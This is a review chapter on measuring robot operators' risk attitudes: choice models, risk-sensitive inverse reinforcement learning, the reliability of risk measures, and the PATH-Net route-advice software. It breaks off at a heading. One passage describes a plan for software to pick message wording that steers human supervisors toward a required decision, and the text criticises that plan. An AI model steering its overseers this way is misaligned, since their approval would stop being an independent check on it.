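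### When more caution predicts more gambling

The second trap is in the model itself. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A more risk-averse person should be less likely to gamble. But combining expected utility with the logistic rule, as many economists do, gives the following probabilities at a sensitivity of 1. (The table uses r, the exponent from earlier sections, where a lower value means more risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester report one minus r.)

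| r | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0 | 23% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −2 | 39% |

Below an r of about 0.25, the probability of gambling rises again, because a strongly curved utility function brings the utilities of all these amounts close together. An extremely cautious person still prefers the $5, but the difference in utility is so small that the logistic rule gives nearly equal probabilities to the two choices.

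As a result, someone who gambles a third of the time could have an r of 0.68 or of −1. The model also cannot detect risk aversion beyond a certain level. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for every risk attitude, and that multiplying the payoffs makes it worse. They then reanalysed the choices of 253 people from an earlier experiment. The average r was 0.34 under the standard model and 0.25 under a model without the flaw. For the most risk-averse participants, the standard model gave −0.46 and the other model gave −0.87.

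Their remedy is to make the attitude random instead of the scores. In this "random parameter" model, the operator's r varies a little from one decision to the next, and they always choose the better option for their r at that moment. Under this model, a person with a lower average r always gambles less often. The article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018 and has drawn a comment entitled *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, so not everyone accepts that the standard model should be abandoned.

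A model works properly with the logistic rule if D always falls as the model's parameter moves towards caution. The Hurwicz example meets this condition, because 6 − 10λ falls steadily as λ rises. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) and loss aversion L also meet it when the alternative is a certain 4. Expected utility with u(x) = x^r may not meet it.

### A pessimist who doesn't mind risk

None of this helps if the operator's beliefs differ from the analyst's. Sending the robot earns 3, 5, 6 or 8 in state c and 0, 4, 7 or 10 in state d, against a certain 4 for holding it back. Consider an operator who cares only about the average but believes that the four outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

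State c: 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.7

State d: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.6

This operator sends the robot in state c and holds it back in state d. An operator who follows the Hurwicz criterion with a λ between 0.6 and 0.8 makes the same choices, as does one who knows the true probabilities but averages over only the worst 60% to 95% of outcomes. The first operator is risk-neutral but has wrong beliefs, which move a tenth of the probability from the third outcome to the first. More decisions of the same kind will never distinguish the three operators, because they would all choose the same way.

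Treating the false belief as noise doesn't help either. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting the sensitivity partly compensated for some systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, but brought no improvement when the simulated person over- or underestimated the chance of good outcomes.

The most direct remedy is to ask operators, before a decision, how many of 100 such sites they would expect to be in each state, and to use their answers in place of the official probabilities. Asking afterwards is less reliable, since operators may adjust their answers to justify the decision. Another remedy is to state the probabilities, as in the test item for robot operators, but people don't always use them, as with the pilots who ignored the odds printed on weather maps.

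The third remedy is to vary the stakes. If the middle payoffs in state d rise from 4 and 7 to 6 and 9, the pessimist's average becomes 4.6 and they send the robot. An operator with a λ of 0.7 still holds it back, because the Hurwicz criterion ignores the middle payoffs. An even better test is to reverse which outcomes are good and bad. An operator with a false belief still overestimates the probability of the same outcome, whereas a risk-averse operator gives extra weight to whichever outcome is now the worst. Suppose a different job, such as certifying part of the site as clear, has payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0 for the same four outcomes, and holding the robot back has a payoff of 6.5. The pessimist, who thinks the first outcome is likely, now expects 6.9 and sends the robot. With the true probabilities the average is only 6.3, so an operator with correct beliefs who is risk-neutral or risk-averse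 holds it back.

### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, usually by assuming that the person cares only about average outcomes. Singh and colleagues, extending earlier work led by Majumdar, drop that assumption. Any coherent risk measure is equivalent to the average outcome under the most pessimistic probability distribution in some set, so they estimate that set instead of choosing a formula such as CVaR in advance.

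The algorithm begins with every possible combination of probabilities and deletes those that the person's behaviour rules out. In a simplified case, a robot earns either 10 or nothing, and the operator sends it instead of taking a certain 4. Sending must then be worth at least 4 even under the most pessimistic probability in the operator's set, so the algorithm deletes every chance of failure above 60%. Each new observation may rule out more. The remaining probabilities always contain the true set, provided that the person never makes a mistake.

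A refusal is much less informative because it implies only that the set contains some chance of failure of at least 60%, so nothing can be deleted. Continuous actions such as pressing a pedal reveal more, since the exact position implies that the person preferred it to pressing slightly more or slightly less. In a simulated example with three possible outcomes, about 20 observations of this kind were enough to recover the set closely. Estimating the set for someone who supervises robots by sending or holding them would take far more observations.

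This exact method becomes too hard to compute for longer sequences of actions, and people make mistakes. Singh and colleagues therefore used a second version for their driving study, which assumes the logistic rule and finds the set of probabilities and the driver's goals that make the observed driving most likely. Ten participants had to closely follow an erratic car. Every 1.5 seconds, the car did nothing, accelerated or braked (with a probability of 0.3 each) or changed lanes (0.1). Participants practised for a minute, then the researchers used one minute of driving to fit the model and the next minute to test it.

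For all ten drivers, the model predicted the distance to the car ahead better than a risk-neutral version did. The improvement averaged about 11%, ranged from 2.6% to 22%, and was largest for the more cautious drivers. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind, compared with three for a driver the model classified as risk-neutral. The model's few failures with the most cautious driver came when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. In one close approach, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral version predicted the driver would move even closer.

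For the most cautious driver, both versions of the model found similar goals, but the risk-neutral one predicted much worse, so different goals probably don't explain the caution as well. This is good evidence that the set of probabilities captures something real about the driver. However, as discussed earlier, the drivers didn't know the probabilities, so the set may reflect a belief rather than an attitude to risk.

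In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ratliff and Mazumdar instead fit a value function based on prospect theory. Singh and colleagues object that this method requires the analyst to choose the form of the risk measure beforehand and takes a lot of computation.

### Noisy or risk-aware?

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robots predict people better with prospect theory than with a "noisy rational" model, which applies the logistic rule to plain averages. In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for being late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), whether participants learned this chance as a percentage, from the record of earlier cars, or not at all, and how long they had to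 decide.

Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was better on average. On a logarithmic measure of prediction error, where lower is better, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the noisy rational model −3.3. Prospect theory's advantage came entirely from the 5% condition. The two models did equally well when the chance of a red light was 95% and stopping was the better choice on average.

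A second study asked 50 people which of two towers they would build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. Most chose the stable tower. The errors were −8.7 for prospect theory and −1.3 for the noisy rational model. Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm, and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot predicted this choice, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, because it no longer reached for the cup the person wanted.

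The practical result is encouraging, though only ten people took part and six of them had worked with the robot before. The model comparison is weaker evidence than the scores suggest. A noisy rational model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average; at best it predicts an even split. Prospect theory has enough parameters to match almost any split in a single choice, and Kwon and colleagues warn of overfitting when data are scarce. Expected utility could also have explained the choice of tower. The averages are 20 and 21 points, so under that model anyone with an r below 0.97 builds the stable one. The study shows that a robot should allow for risk aversion, but not that prospect theory is the right way to model it.

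July 2026 simulations by Tung and colleagues suggest that collecting more data does not correct a wrong model. In the simulations, a program learned users' values from how they compared robot movements. The team simulated 50 outcomes for each of seven possible movements in a scene, and described each outcome by features such as distance to pedestrians, progress and collisions. The simulated users compared pairs of movements according to the logistic rule. Some followed prospect theory with the usual parameters, and others were more sensitive to risk, with a loss aversion of 3.

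For both groups, the program that assumed prospect theory kept improving as the number of comparisons grew, but the one that assumed expected utility never did as well. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated other biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of error did far more harm than the errors themselves.

When Gagne and Dayan fitted a model without risk aversion to simulated risk-averse choices, the estimates wrongly indicated slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice. An analyst could make the same mistake about an operator who keeps holding the robot back after conditions have improved. Gagne and Dayan also ran a check that any analyst can repeat. They simulated decisions from the estimated values, estimated those values again from the simulated decisions, and compared the two sets. With 200 trials per person, the original and recovered CVaR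 shares had a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation would probably be lower with only 15 mission decisions.

### Estimating during live operation

An estimate updated during missions would be based on decisions with real stakes, and the data would accumulate without extra work by the operator. It could also track changes in the operator's attitude. Updating it takes little computation, since each decision in the three-refusals example requires three multiplications and a rescaling, and Singh and colleagues' first algorithm also processes one observation at a time.

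The software can follow changes in an operator's attitude only if it gives older decisions less weight. Suppose the operator holds the robot back three times in state d and then, after a briefing, sends it three times. At a sensitivity of 1, ordinary updating gives a probability of 87% to a λ of 0.5, which doesn't describe the operator well either before or after the briefing. If the software instead spreads a tenth of the probability equally over the three values of λ before each decision, the same six decisions give 54% to 0.2, 43% to 0.5 and 3% to 0.8. However, the estimate then never becomes very certain, even for an operator whose attitude hasn't changed.

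The software also needs a record of what the operator saw, which options they had, what each was worth and what they believed about the site. Asking the operator to estimate the chance of success before some decisions would help to separate a change of attitude from a change of belief. The record should also note whether the operator decided before or after seeing advice. Otherwise, when the software recommends caution and the operator complies, it will treat that compliance as evidence that the operator is cautious.

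Missions seldom supply the most informative choices, so Liu and colleagues choose each question to best distinguish the two attitudes that are most probable so far. Occasionally they use a random pair of attitudes instead, in case the early answers were misleading. They prove that this method finds the right attitude among the candidates as long as the person reliably chooses their preferred option more than half the time. When two attitudes predict different answers, the person's answer changes the odds between them by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the payoffs, so units no longer matter. But the analyst still has to choose the factor, and Liu and colleagues warn that too large a value leads to overconfidence.

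With a factor of e (about 2.7), three refusals in state d would raise the probability of λ = 0.8 to 91%. The values 0.2 and 0.5 would remain equally probable, because operators with either value should send the robot there. The next question should therefore distinguish between 0.2 and 0.5. Nobody can arrange a real fire for that purpose, and sending a robot into danger to learn about its operator would be hard to defend. The software could instead ask a hypothetical question between missions and give the answer less weight than a real decision.

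## Checking that the estimate measures something stable

A software estimate that puts an operator's caution weight at 0.7 may reflect a lasting attitude, or only the wording of the questions and luck in the last few missions. Four checks help tell these apart: whether the same person gets a similar score again, whether the score agrees with other measures, whether it stays similar when the wording, stakes or robot changes, and whether it predicts decisions on the job. They are best done in that order, because a score that doesn't repeat is very unlikely to pass the other three. The evidence on the first two comes from the general public, not from robot operators.

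### Repeating the measurement

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines data from 33 long-running studies in which people answered the same questions or did the same tasks more than once. The data cover 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things such as drinking. In behavioural measures, they choose between lotteries or do a similar task.

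The average reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural ones. Propensity questions about risks at work, the closest to an operator's situation, had the lowest reliability among propensity measures (0.52). The reliability of behavioural tasks was low in every area, from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment.

These figures leave out real changes in people's attitudes. Bagaïni and colleagues separated such changes from random error with a formula that can be written as

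correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − g^t))

Here c is the share of the non-random differences between people that can change over time, and g is how stable that share is from one year to the next. When t = 0, nobody has had time to change, so only random error lowers the correlation. With invented values of 0.6 for reliability, 0.5 for c and 0.8 for g, the correlation falls from 0.6 at the start to 0.40 after five years, so even a good score becomes outdated.

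### What 0.25 means for one operator

A reliability of 0.25 means that random error accounts for three quarters of the differences between people's scores. Suppose an operator scores one standard deviation above the average for caution, higher than about 84% of colleagues. The best estimate of their lasting attitude is only a quarter of a standard deviation above average, and there is a 28% chance that they are actually less cautious than average. At a reliability of 0.61, that chance is 11%. (These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

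Ranking operators by their test scores is also error-prone. Of two operators, the one with the more cautious score is actually more cautious 67% of the time. This would be 79% at a reliability of 0.61, and 50% for a coin toss.

Repeating a test makes its scores more reliable, and the formula given earlier for the number of items also gives the number of repetitions needed. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a task with a reliability of 0.25 needs twelve repetitions, while a questionnaire with 0.61 needs three. Most of the behavioural tasks already consisted of several choices, so the operator would have to do the entire task twelve times rather than make twelve choices. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024), which tested more than 250 people over several days, concludes that stable scores may require more than one session.

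The figure could be even lower for operators, because selection and training make them more alike. If lasting differences between operators had half the variance found in the public, and random error stayed the same, a reliability of 0.25 would fall to 0.14.

### Agreement with other measures

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same supposed trait agree. Bagaïni and colleagues checked this for 356 measures and 460,333 people and found an average correlation of 0.17. The correlation was 0.41 among propensity measures, 0.21 among frequency measures and 0.20 among behavioural measures. Across types, it was 0.15 between propensity and behaviour, 0.06 between propensity and frequency, and 0.02 between frequency and behaviour.

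At a correlation of 0.15, a questionnaire and a lottery test would agree on which of two operators is more cautious about 55% of the time. Random error explains some of the disagreement. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, even if they capture the same attitude. But 0.15 is well below 0.39, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations. Whether two measures covered the same area of life explained 11%, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. This is a good reason to test operators on choices from their own work.

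The best evidence that people have a general attitude to risk comes from Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They had 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. They then fitted a model in which each score could reflect a general factor, like the general factor of intelligence, and more specific factors such as health, money, traffic or work. The general factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 when 109 of the participants repeated everything six months later, compared with averages of 0.68 for single propensity measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones.

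However, this factor hardly appeared in the behavioural tasks. The model explained 31% of the differences in scores, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, about 19% of the total. The factor came almost entirely from what people said about their willingness to take risks and about habits such as smoking. When Frey and colleagues kept only the 13 best-fitting measures, none was a behavioural task. People's average ranks across the behavioural tasks were spread almost as they would be if the ranks had been assigned at random.

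One explanation is that the tasks measure risk attitudes poorly. They differ in presentation and in the thinking they require, and the payments may be too small to matter to people. Another is that questionnaire results correlate with each other because people answer all the questionnaires from the same self-image. Frey and colleagues argue that this self-image is at least partly accurate. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew the person, while the correlation for behavioural tasks was only about 0.1.

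According to *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* (2018), the tasks agreed no better when researchers used prospect-theory parameters, such as loss aversion, instead of raw scores.

The findings of Bagaïni and colleagues and of Frey and colleagues are therefore more compatible than they seem. People probably do have a lasting general attitude to risk, and questionnaires measure it better than a single lottery task. But a questionnaire score has no unit that a planner can use, and nobody has shown that a trait visible in smoking and extreme sports also governs when someone sends a robot into a fire. Repeated choices from the operator's own work are still the more promising source for a risk setting, provided they pass the remaining checks.

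### Changing the wording

De Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, tested how wording affects people who supervise drones. Twenty graduate students each supervised three simulated drones. Some were told that the drones were looking for eight earthquake victims and had eight first-aid kits to deliver. The others were told that the drones were collecting rocks on Mars and had eight containers. The screen was the same for both stories.

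Each student did ten missions of about three minutes each. When a drone found something, the student had ten seconds to decide whether to use a kit or container, and silence counted as no. Some messages gave the odds positively, such as a 60% chance that the kit would be useful, while others gave the same odds negatively, as a 40% chance that it would be wasted. The students never learned how many victims they had helped or how many good rocks they had collected.

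De Souza and colleagues analysed 1,982 decisions. Positive wording multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.3, enough to turn an even chance into 56%. The earthquake story multiplied them by about 1.4, but the evidence for this is weaker, because each student saw only one story and the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual level. Students also said yes more often after they had used several kits or containers.

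They also fitted curves to show how often students said yes at each chance of success. In the earthquake story, the tipping point, where yes and no are equally likely, was a 36% chance of success with positive wording and 38% with negative wording. In the Mars story, it was 40% and 46%.

The negative wording also made the curves flatter. In the earthquake story, it lowered the share of yes answers from 98% to 88% when the chance of success was 60%, but raised it from 7% to 17% when the chance was 20%. A simple dislike of losses would have lowered both. Misreading is a likelier cause, since some students said that at first they looked only at the number and didn't notice there were two kinds of message. A student who misreads an 80% chance of waste as an 80% chance of success will say yes to a delivery that is likely to fail. So part of the apparent change in risk attitude may come from students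 misjudging the chance of success.

### Predicting the drone supervisors' answers

De Souza and colleagues then built a prediction model based on prospect theory. With the notation changed slightly, it scores a yes as

(h − k) × p + (h − L × k) × w(p)

where p is the chance of success, h stands for doing a good job (0 or 1), k is the value of keeping the kit, L is loss aversion and w(p) is the decision weight. The first part is the plain value of the decision and the second adds the feeling of gain or loss. The score for no swaps h and k and replaces p with 1 − p. The value of k falls as kits run out, because students guarded their first kits and gave away later ones more freely. The model predicts the answer with the higher score.

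The model uses the curves of how often students said yes as its decision weights. This is a weakness because those curves also reflect how much students valued the kits and how often they misread the messages, so they don't isolate how students weighed probabilities.

The model correctly predicted about 82% of the decisions in each story, clearly better than always predicting yes, which would have been right 65% of the time for the earthquake and 55% for Mars. But many of those decisions were easy, with a very high or very low chance of success. When the chance was between 40% and 60%, accuracy in the earthquake story fell to 76%, the same as always predicting yes. In the Mars story, the model was right in 72% of these cases, compared with 59% for always predicting yes.

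The model is also pooled, so one set of values describes all 20 students. De Souza and colleagues tested it on decisions they had held back, but these came from the same students whose other decisions were used to build it. The 82% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new operator, and no evidence of whether one operator is more cautious than another. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that people respond differently, and suggest grouping people with similar values.

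They aim to have software predict how the operator will respond to each wording of a message, then show the one most likely to produce the decision the mission guidelines require. They planned to test this next in live operation.

They don't discuss the obvious objection that this manipulates the person who is meant to supervise. An operator is there partly to notice when the guidelines or the software are wrong. If the software picks its words to get a yes, the operator's approval is no longer an independent check, even though the log shows that a human approved the action.

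Designers always influence operators, because every message has to be worded somehow, but choosing the clearest wording once for everyone is very different from choosing it each time to get the answer you want. The software can also give both figures, such as "60% useful, 40% wasted", which leaves the decision with the operator and makes that decision better evidence of their attitude.

### Changing the stakes or the robot

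An operator's caution may also depend on who or what is in danger. Schaefer, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Attitudes Toward Risk and Effort Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Heterogeneous Team Operations*, had 21 people send a soldier, a robot or a team of both to rescue civilians from dangerous places. Participants avoided risk when they sent either one alone. When they sent the team, they still avoided risk for the soldier, but for the robot they avoided effort instead.

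So a test with the robot alone would have overstated how much these people protected it in a mixed team. Their underlying attitude may not have changed, and the possible loss of a soldier may instead have made losing a robot seem less serious. Either way, a risk setting estimated for a robot working alone should not be used when people work beside it.

Making a robot seem human can make people less willing to risk it. In a simulation that University of South Australia researchers developed with the US Air Force Academy, teams with a personified robot were 12% less likely to put it in danger of destruction than teams with an ordinary one (University of South Australia, 2019). To spare it, they worked harder and took more simulated personal risks, and they achieved about as much overall. The university's announcement omits the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the 12%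 is.

The result also shows that counting only what happens to the robot can mislead. By that count, the teams with the personified robot were more cautious, although they accepted more danger to themselves. Researchers should therefore state which losses a caution score covers.

Not every change to a robot affects people's risk-taking. In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (2024), 56 people inflated simulated balloons, a common test of risk-taking. Customising their robot made no significant difference to how far they inflated them. Their risk-taking did change when a robot was present, but everyone had done the round without a robot first, so practice could explain the change.

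### What people say and what they do

A measure is useful only if it predicts decisions, and people's descriptions of themselves may not. Suresh and colleagues, whose supermarket study compared several formal models, also gave their 82 participants a questionnaire about risk-taking. Most of the participants were engineers in their twenties. They imagined working as shoppers for a grocery delivery service, where finishing quickly brings better ratings and tips, and chose between three paths to the milk:

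| Path | Time | Sick people on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 minutes | 0 or 1 |
| Middle | 10 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| Short | 5 minutes | 2 or 3 |

Each person made nine choices, in random order, that varied in the level of sickness and the chance of being coughed at. Afterwards they rated eight statements about themselves, such as "I commonly make risky decisions".

With the long path scored as 0, the middle one as 0.5 and the short one as 1, the average choice was 0.60. The average questionnaire score, on the same scale, was also about 0.6. But individual answers were unrelated to individual choices (p = 0.936), so the similar averages don't show that the questionnaire works well. One participant's choices were 0.94 points riskier than their answers suggested, and another's were 0.84 points safer.

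With 82 people, a result this close to zero is still compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.2, so it fits the 0.15 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between propensity and behaviour. Either value is too low to be much use for judging an individual. The choices were also an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because the shortest path was always the riskiest and an impatient person would have looked like a risk-taker.

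On average, participants' choices were only 0.02 points riskier than their questionnaire scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages therefore don't support the claim in UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, that participants consistently underestimated their willingness to take risks. Participants did slightly underestimate their haste, by 0.09 points on a second questionnaire.

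For decisions at work, the closest evidence comes from pilots. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Normal Operations* (2022) describes a study by Pauley and O'Hare in which 27 pilots rated how likely they would be to take off on various flights. The more risk-tolerant pilots had been involved in significantly more hazardous events. But the review rates the study as weak, and the events came before the test, so surviving them may have made the pilots more tolerant of risk. Hunter's much larger study found no link between risk tolerance and hazardous events. An operator measure has to predict later behaviour, and neither study tested whether risk tolerance did.

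### A minimum validation protocol

The average behavioural task falls below the conventional thresholds for both test–retest reliability and convergent validity. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives these thresholds as a correlation of 0.8 between repeats of a test, usually 7 to 14 days apart, and at least 0.5 between two measures of the same construct.

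Testing more operators also makes the estimate of reliability more precise. If 30 operators take a test twice and the correlation is 0.8, the true value could plausibly be from 0.62 to 0.90. With 100 operators, the range narrows to 0.72 to 0.86. Few teams are that large, so several may have to pool their results.

1. **Write the plan first.** Before collecting data, record the formula, the payoffs, the wording, the intended use and the pass marks. Otherwise it is tempting to try several versions and report the one that passes.

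2. **Measure everyone twice.** Leave one or two weeks between the sessions, and use equivalent items rather than identical ones so that operators can't repeat answers from memory. The correlation should be at least 0.8. Compare the averages as well, because the correlation stays high if everyone becomes more cautious by the same amount. Then count how many operators would have received a different risk setting the second time.

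3. **Compare the score with another measure from the same work.** This could be a set of recorded inspections in a simulator, or ratings by colleagues who know how the operator works. The correlation should be at least 0.5. Also test the operators' skill and ask them to estimate the chances of success. If the score follows those results more closely than it follows the second measure, it probably reflects skill or belief rather than attitude.

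4. **Change one thing at a time.** Present the same choices as gains and as losses, with low and high stakes, and with each robot the team uses, both alone and beside people. Every operator should see both versions, in random order. Then compare the shift with the differences between operators. A shift of five percentage points in the tipping point matters little if operators differ by 30 points, but a lot if they differ by six.

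5. **Predict decisions that played no part in the estimate.** The individual scores should predict them better than two simpler methods: always predicting the most common decision in that situation, and using one model for all operators. Suppose the individual scores raise accuracy from 76% to 82%, and the two sets of predictions differ in a fifth of cases. It then takes about 430 decisions to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the improvement isn't luck. At two decisions per mission, that is more than 200 missions, so most of this test will have to take place in a simulator, with a smaller check on real missions.

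6. **Limit the use to what passed.** If the scores don't repeat, or predict no better than the pooled model, use one estimate for the whole team instead of individual ones. If they hold up for only one robot or one wording, use them only there. Repeat the second step every year, and after any change of robot, interface or penalty for losing a machine.

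## Building the estimate into advice and control software

A designer can use an estimate that passes these checks to predict what the operator will decide, to tailor the advice they get, or to choose the risk setting of a planner that acts without them. A given error in the estimate does the least harm in prediction and the most in an autonomous planner.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose an operator's caution weight λ is 0.7, but the software estimates it at 0.9. In state c of Vilisov's decision tree, sending the robot earns 5.0 on average and holding it back earns 4. This operator would send the robot, but someone with a λ of 0.9 would hold it back.

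Software that only predicts the operator's decision would forecast a refusal and might not prepare a route. The team would then lose a few seconds when the order to send the robot came. The harm stays this small only while the operator makes the decision. Software that acts on a predicted approval without waiting for the real one is an autonomous planner, and its errors are as serious as a planner's.

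The harm from wrong advice depends on how many decisions it changes. In the second study by Crandall and colleagues, highlighting the recommended robots changed only about one choice in ten. If wrong advice to hold the robot back changed choices at the same rate, it would lower the score by an average of 0.1 points per decision. An autonomous planner with the same wrong setting would hold the robot back every time and lose a full point per decision.

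A planner also applies its setting far more often than an operator makes a decision. An operator might reasonably accept a 1% chance of losing the robot once in a mission. If a planner allows the same chance in each of 100 independent manoeuvres, the overall chance of losing the robot is 63%.

For the same reason, an estimate from one kind of decision may not suit another. In the draft test item for robot operators, someone who sends the robot only once its chance of success reaches 65% has a conditional value at risk (CVaR) share of 58% to 75%, compared with about 10% in typical robot software. Using the operator's share in a planner that sets distances from obstacles would make the planner take far more risk than usual, even though the operator's answer was not about obstacles. An estimate for such a planner should come from decisions about routes and clearances.

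Planners with an adjustable risk level already exist. One is STEP, a planner for rough ground that its developers took to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest for robots in tunnels and caves. These planners lack a sound way to set the level to match a particular operator's risk attitude.

### PATH-Net, from questionnaire to route

PATH-Net, the software that Meng and colleagues built to suggest routes and speeds to remote drivers, both estimates a driver's risk attitude and uses the estimate in its advice. The driver first rates five questionnaire items from 1 to 5. One item describes safety-oriented behaviour and is reverse-scored. PATH-Net classes drivers who score 18 or more in total as "aggressive", 14 to 17 as "neutral" and 13 or less as "conservative". It then sets a preference parameter, ρ, to −0.9 for aggressive drivers, 0 for neutral ones and 0.9 for conservative ones.

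This is the weakest step. The questionnaire covers drivers' confidence in their own control as well as their preference for efficiency or safety, so a skilled driver may score as more aggressive than an unskilled one with the same attitude to risk. The cut-offs also turn small errors into large ones. If scores had a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure) and a reliability of 0.7, a driver whose true score is in the middle of the neutral band would score outside it more than a third of the time.

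The next step does not use the driver's preference. A laser scanner and a camera supply an overhead map of a square of ground 10 metres across, divided into cells 10 centimetres wide. A neural network combines this map with the vehicle's speed, turning and tilt over the last three seconds to produce five candidate cost maps and five candidate speed maps. Costs range from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and speeds go up to 1.2 metres per second.

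The network learned the costs from recorded drives by inverse reinforcement learning. Training lowers the cost of cells that the drivers crossed and raises the cost of cells that the planner's trial routes kept crossing. A high cost therefore means that drivers tended to avoid that kind of ground, whether because it was dangerous or looked bad on camera.

The five candidates differ because each started from different random values and learned from a different random sample of drives. None of them stands for a cautious or a bold driver. The preference matters only when the software combines them, cell by cell. It sorts the five costs and averages the highest ones:

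number of costs averaged = 5 × (1 − ρ)/2, rounded up

Suppose the five candidate costs for one cell are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the candidate speeds are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. The software averages a chosen number of the highest costs, following the idea of CVaR, which is the average over a chosen worst share. For the speed, it ranks the candidates from slowest to fastest and takes the one whose rank equals the number of costs averaged.

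| Setting | Score | Drivers | Costs averaged | Resulting cost | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 18 to 25 | 4 | All five | 0.34 | 1.1 m/s |
| Neutral | 14 to 17 | 6 | Highest three | 0.47 | 0.7 m/s |
| Conservative | 5 to 13 | 5 | Highest one | 0.80 | 0.4 m/s |

Finally, a planner tries many possible trajectories and favours those with a low total cost, little speeding and a short remaining distance to the goal.

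The labels are misleading because the "neutral" setting combines cautious costs with middling speeds. For cost, the aggressive setting uses a plain average, which is risk-neutral, and the neutral setting averages over the worst 60% of the candidates, which is cautious. The cost scale therefore has no risk-seeking end. The speed scale covers both risk-seeking and cautious choices, because the aggressive setting takes the fastest candidate and the neutral setting takes the middle one.

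The scale is also coarser than it looks, because five candidates allow only five different averages. In the example, these are 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.80, and every ρ from 0.6 to 1 gives the same map.

A deeper problem is that the five costs come from five similarly trained models, not from five possible outcomes for the vehicle. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging level is not a true probability. If all five models give a ditch a cost of 0.3, its cost stays at 0.3 at every setting, even if the driver strongly wants to avoid ditches. The cost setting determines how much weight the software gives to the highest estimates when the models disagree. The places where they disagree may not be the most dangerous for the vehicle.

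### Matched and mismatched settings

The data came from 15 people who each drove a small vehicle across a hillside near Beijing 15 times, for a total of 225 drives. They could choose a long route over gentle slopes or a more direct one over slopes of up to 30 degrees. Nine drivers supplied data for training, three for monitoring the training, and three, one from each group, for testing. The table shows how far PATH-Net's recommendations were from what the aggressive and conservative test drivers did.

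| Setting | Path error, aggressive driver | Path error, conservative driver | Speed error, aggressive driver | Speed error, conservative driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

Compared with the neutral setting, the matched setting roughly halves the path error and the opposite setting doubles it. The opposite setting also has a larger path error than two earlier systems with no preference setting (0.36 to 0.39 metres).

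These figures show how sure a designer has to be before personalising. If the software picks the right extreme for the aggressive driver with probability p and the wrong one otherwise, the expected error is 0.17p + 0.61(1 − p), which is lower than the neutral setting's 0.31 only if p is above 68%. For the conservative driver, the threshold is 67%. A single lottery task would barely reach that threshold, because even someone with a clearly cautious score has a 28% chance of being less cautious than average.

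The settings greatly change the vehicle's clearance and recommended speed. Its closest approach to an obstacle was 0.18 metres (less than two map cells) at the aggressive setting, 0.35 metres at the neutral one and 0.62 metres at the conservative one. The average recommended speeds were 1.07, 0.68 and 0.43 metres per second respectively, so a 100-metre drive would take about a minute and a half, two and a half minutes or almost four minutes.

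However, the comparison used only one aggressive and one conservative driver. The spread that Meng and colleagues report is between drives by the same person, so it doesn't show how well the settings would fit other people. Even if the questionnaire were no better than a coin toss, both drivers would match their labels one time in four.

The study also doesn't show that drivers benefit from matched advice, because it didn't compare matched with mismatched advice. Workload ratings were lower with PATH-Net's recommendations, but Meng and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the recommendations reduced workload, because everyone first rated the workload they expected without recommendations and then rated the same type of task after reviewing them.

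### Measuring agreement and the benefit of personalisation

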